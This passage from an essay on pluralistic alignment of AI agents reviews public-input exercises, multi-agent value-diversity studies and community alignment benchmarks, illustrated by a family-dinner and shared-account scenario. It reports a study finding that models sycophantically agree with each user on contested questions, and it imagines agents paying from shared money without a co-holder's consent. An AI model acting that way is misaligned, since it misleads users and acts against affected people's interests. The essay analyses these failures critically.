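Developers can also ask the public about a model's general rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt in a series. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the company's Model Spec, and found people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI says participants also rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10.

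All of this concerned answers rather than actions. Someone may prefer a response that explains both sides of a dispute about family money and still be furious if an agent spends their money. OpenAI used only the preferences that participants agreed on and left their disagreements for future research. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained on principles supplied by members of the public. The model showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and performed equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. These are improvements in what the model says, but they don't show how it would carry out an action such as a payment.

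Two other exercises did cover actions. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Participants received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if, for example, an agent had to get approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, people in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. They wanted users to tell the agent their norms directly rather than have it guess from their location or language.

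These preferences support having the agent ask rather than guess, but they concern what users tell the agent and don't cover what the cousin thinks. Meta and the other companies in the forum also have a commercial interest in agents, though outside academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

The other exercise was a survey of more than a thousand people, summarised in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. About eight in ten preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this made them slower. The examples included handling money and organising family logistics, so the question was similar to the dinner case. Three-quarters thought it very important to have automatic refunds when AI makes a financial mistake. But it is unclear from the summary whose permission people had in mind, and most may have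 imagined giving it themselves.

Public input can support a general rule, such as requiring an agent to ask before making a final payment, but it can't show what a particular person would accept. If eight in ten people want an agent to ask, the other two may find the questions a nuisance.

### Disagreement lost on the way to an action

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that agents make pluralism harder because they remember earlier steps, use tools, delegate tasks and act over long periods. Developers therefore have to consider how an agent resolves conflicts along the way and when it brings a person back in, as well as what it finally says. Suppose an agent writes a balanced summary of why the relative might or might not want the restaurant to know about the diabetes, then passes the booking to a second agent. If the second agent enters the diabetes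 in the "medical conditions" box on the restaurant's form, the summary has made no difference to the relative.

Ratto and colleagues criticise all three kinds of pluralism. A list of opinions leaves out the roles and duties that people's opinions come from. Steering treats a conflict between people as a setting to adjust. A population's spread of views can reflect inequality, and somebody has to decide which population to use. Ratto and colleagues propose agents that represent different roles, give reasons to one another, and end the discussion by a vote, an arbitrator's decision or a referral to a person.

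An agent needs an ending like this because a discussion without one never leads to an action. Ratto and colleagues have not yet built or tested their design. Its weakness at the dinner would be that an agent playing the cousin can only guess what the real cousin thinks. If the agent playing the cousin loses the argument, the real cousin still hasn't agreed to the result.

Disagreement can also disappear when a model is sycophantic. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that a model can seem pluralistic overall while agreeing with each person it talks to. Suppose the user says that family money is for everyone, and the assistant agrees. The cousin then tells the same assistant that nobody should touch the account without asking, and it agrees again. A researcher who read both conversations would find both views represented, but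 neither person has heard the other's view, and only the user's agent is about to make a payment.

They propose three habits to counter this. At the dinner, they might look like this:

- Scoping means admitting the limits of a view: "I only know how you see the account."
- Signalling means pointing out a conflict: "Your cousin may expect you to ask first."
- Repair means changing position for a good reason, such as an old message in which the cousin agreed to such payments, and not because the user has become impatient.

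Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100. Both models tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions and were poor at revising their positions for good reasons. The test was small, and the models are no longer current. The researchers acknowledge that somebody has to decide which reasons count as good.

An agent can point out a disagreement without resolving it, and this is most useful before it acts. For example, warning the user about the cousin's objection helps little after the payment. If the agent knows about the objection only from a private message, it can suggest that the user ask the cousin.

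*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 91 invented cases in which goals conflicted, people with a legitimate interest disagreed, or important information was missing. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, and 27.2% did so at least partly. The cases were designed to expose such failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models perform in everyday use. This test, too, scored answers rather than actions.

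Their advice does extend to actions. Limits such as those on safety and privacy come first. If information is missing, the model should ask, decline to answer or refer the matter to someone else. If people continue to disagree, the model can preserve several positions, adapt to a legitimate context or involve the people concerned. An agent can preserve several positions about the deposit only until the restaurant's deadline.

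### Diversity across many agents

Perhaps no single agent has to be pluralistic. If each agent acts on its own user's values, a society of agents could be as varied as the people it serves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested whether this happens. They told five agents to answer a large international survey of values as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and measured how much the agents' answers differed. The most common human answers in the five countries gave a diversity score of 44.07. When one model played all five roles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 18 models tested, at 36.12, and GPT-5.4 scored 25.06.

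How well the agents matched their assigned countries was almost uncorrelated with how much they differed from one another (correlation −0.12). One agent can be fairly close to the Brazilian answers and another fairly close to the Chinese ones while both lie between the two. A developer who tested each agent separately would miss this. Using different models for different agents helped, but the best combination raised the diversity score by only 1.65 points. When agents saw one another's answers, each moved slightly closer to its own country's answers, but the agents also became more alike.

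Xu and colleagues also had groups of agents divide public money, and the more diverse groups funded a broader range of priorities. The human score in their comparison is conservative in one respect, because it uses each country's most common answers and so ignores disagreement within countries. If real agents behave as those in the study did, people with unusual values may find that their agents make more typical choices than they would make themselves.

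Even a perfectly diverse set of agents would use the shared account. The user's agent might pay the restaurant's deposit from it, and the cousin's agent might claim the money back an hour later. The restaurant would then lose the deposit, even though each agent had followed its own principal's values.

### Local versions and plural institutions

Defenders can fairly reply that nobody proposed using all three kinds of pluralism for every task. Sorensen and colleagues say that each kind suits different situations and that one model may not be able to satisfy all three. An agent could list its options while planning, use the spread of views in a population to decide whether to ask, and adopt a guest's perspective when writing to that guest. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that pluralism matters more for agents because they often represent the interests of several parties.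 That is a good reason to want a method, but the argument doesn't provide one.

Another reply is to give different communities different defaults, which can greatly reduce mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier example belong to two communities of 500, and that 450 people in the first and 150 in the second accept late reminders. Agents that send late reminders to everyone in the first community and no one in the second make 200 mismatches, half as many as agents that send them to everyone in both. The defaults are still wrong for the 50 people who object in the first community and the 150 who accept reminders in the second.

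Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, defend aligning models to communities as a middle way between one standard for everybody, which neglects minorities, and a separate model for each person, which costs too much and needs data that most people haven't provided. They tested 17 models on 6,919 communities from the discussion site Reddit. When models had to pick the reply a community preferred from about four options, the best model was right 40% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. Models did worse on small communities, and a family is smaller than almost all the communities tested. Tests of how newer models adapt to local norms also found large gaps.

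An agent planning a dinner that brings two communities together still needs a rule for choosing between their defaults. OpenAI has mentioned the possibility of several sets of defaults reflecting different values, but has not said who would choose between them for someone who isn't a user.

The last reply is that institutions, rather than models, should preserve differences. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) accepts that developers can design training to preserve disagreement, but argues that companies want consistent products that scale easily, which favours a single way of behaving unless institutions commit to pluralism. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly argue that oversight should cover the interfaces and feedback systems around a model, because these can reward agreement even when the model is well trained.

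For the deposit, such an institution could be as modest as a bank option that lets two account holders require both their approvals for any payment above €50. The user's agent would then have to wait for the cousin's answer and wouldn't need to predict it. The family could also write its own account rules for everyone's agents to follow. As long as the eldest brother didn't write them alone, these rules would fit this family's customs better than any national average.
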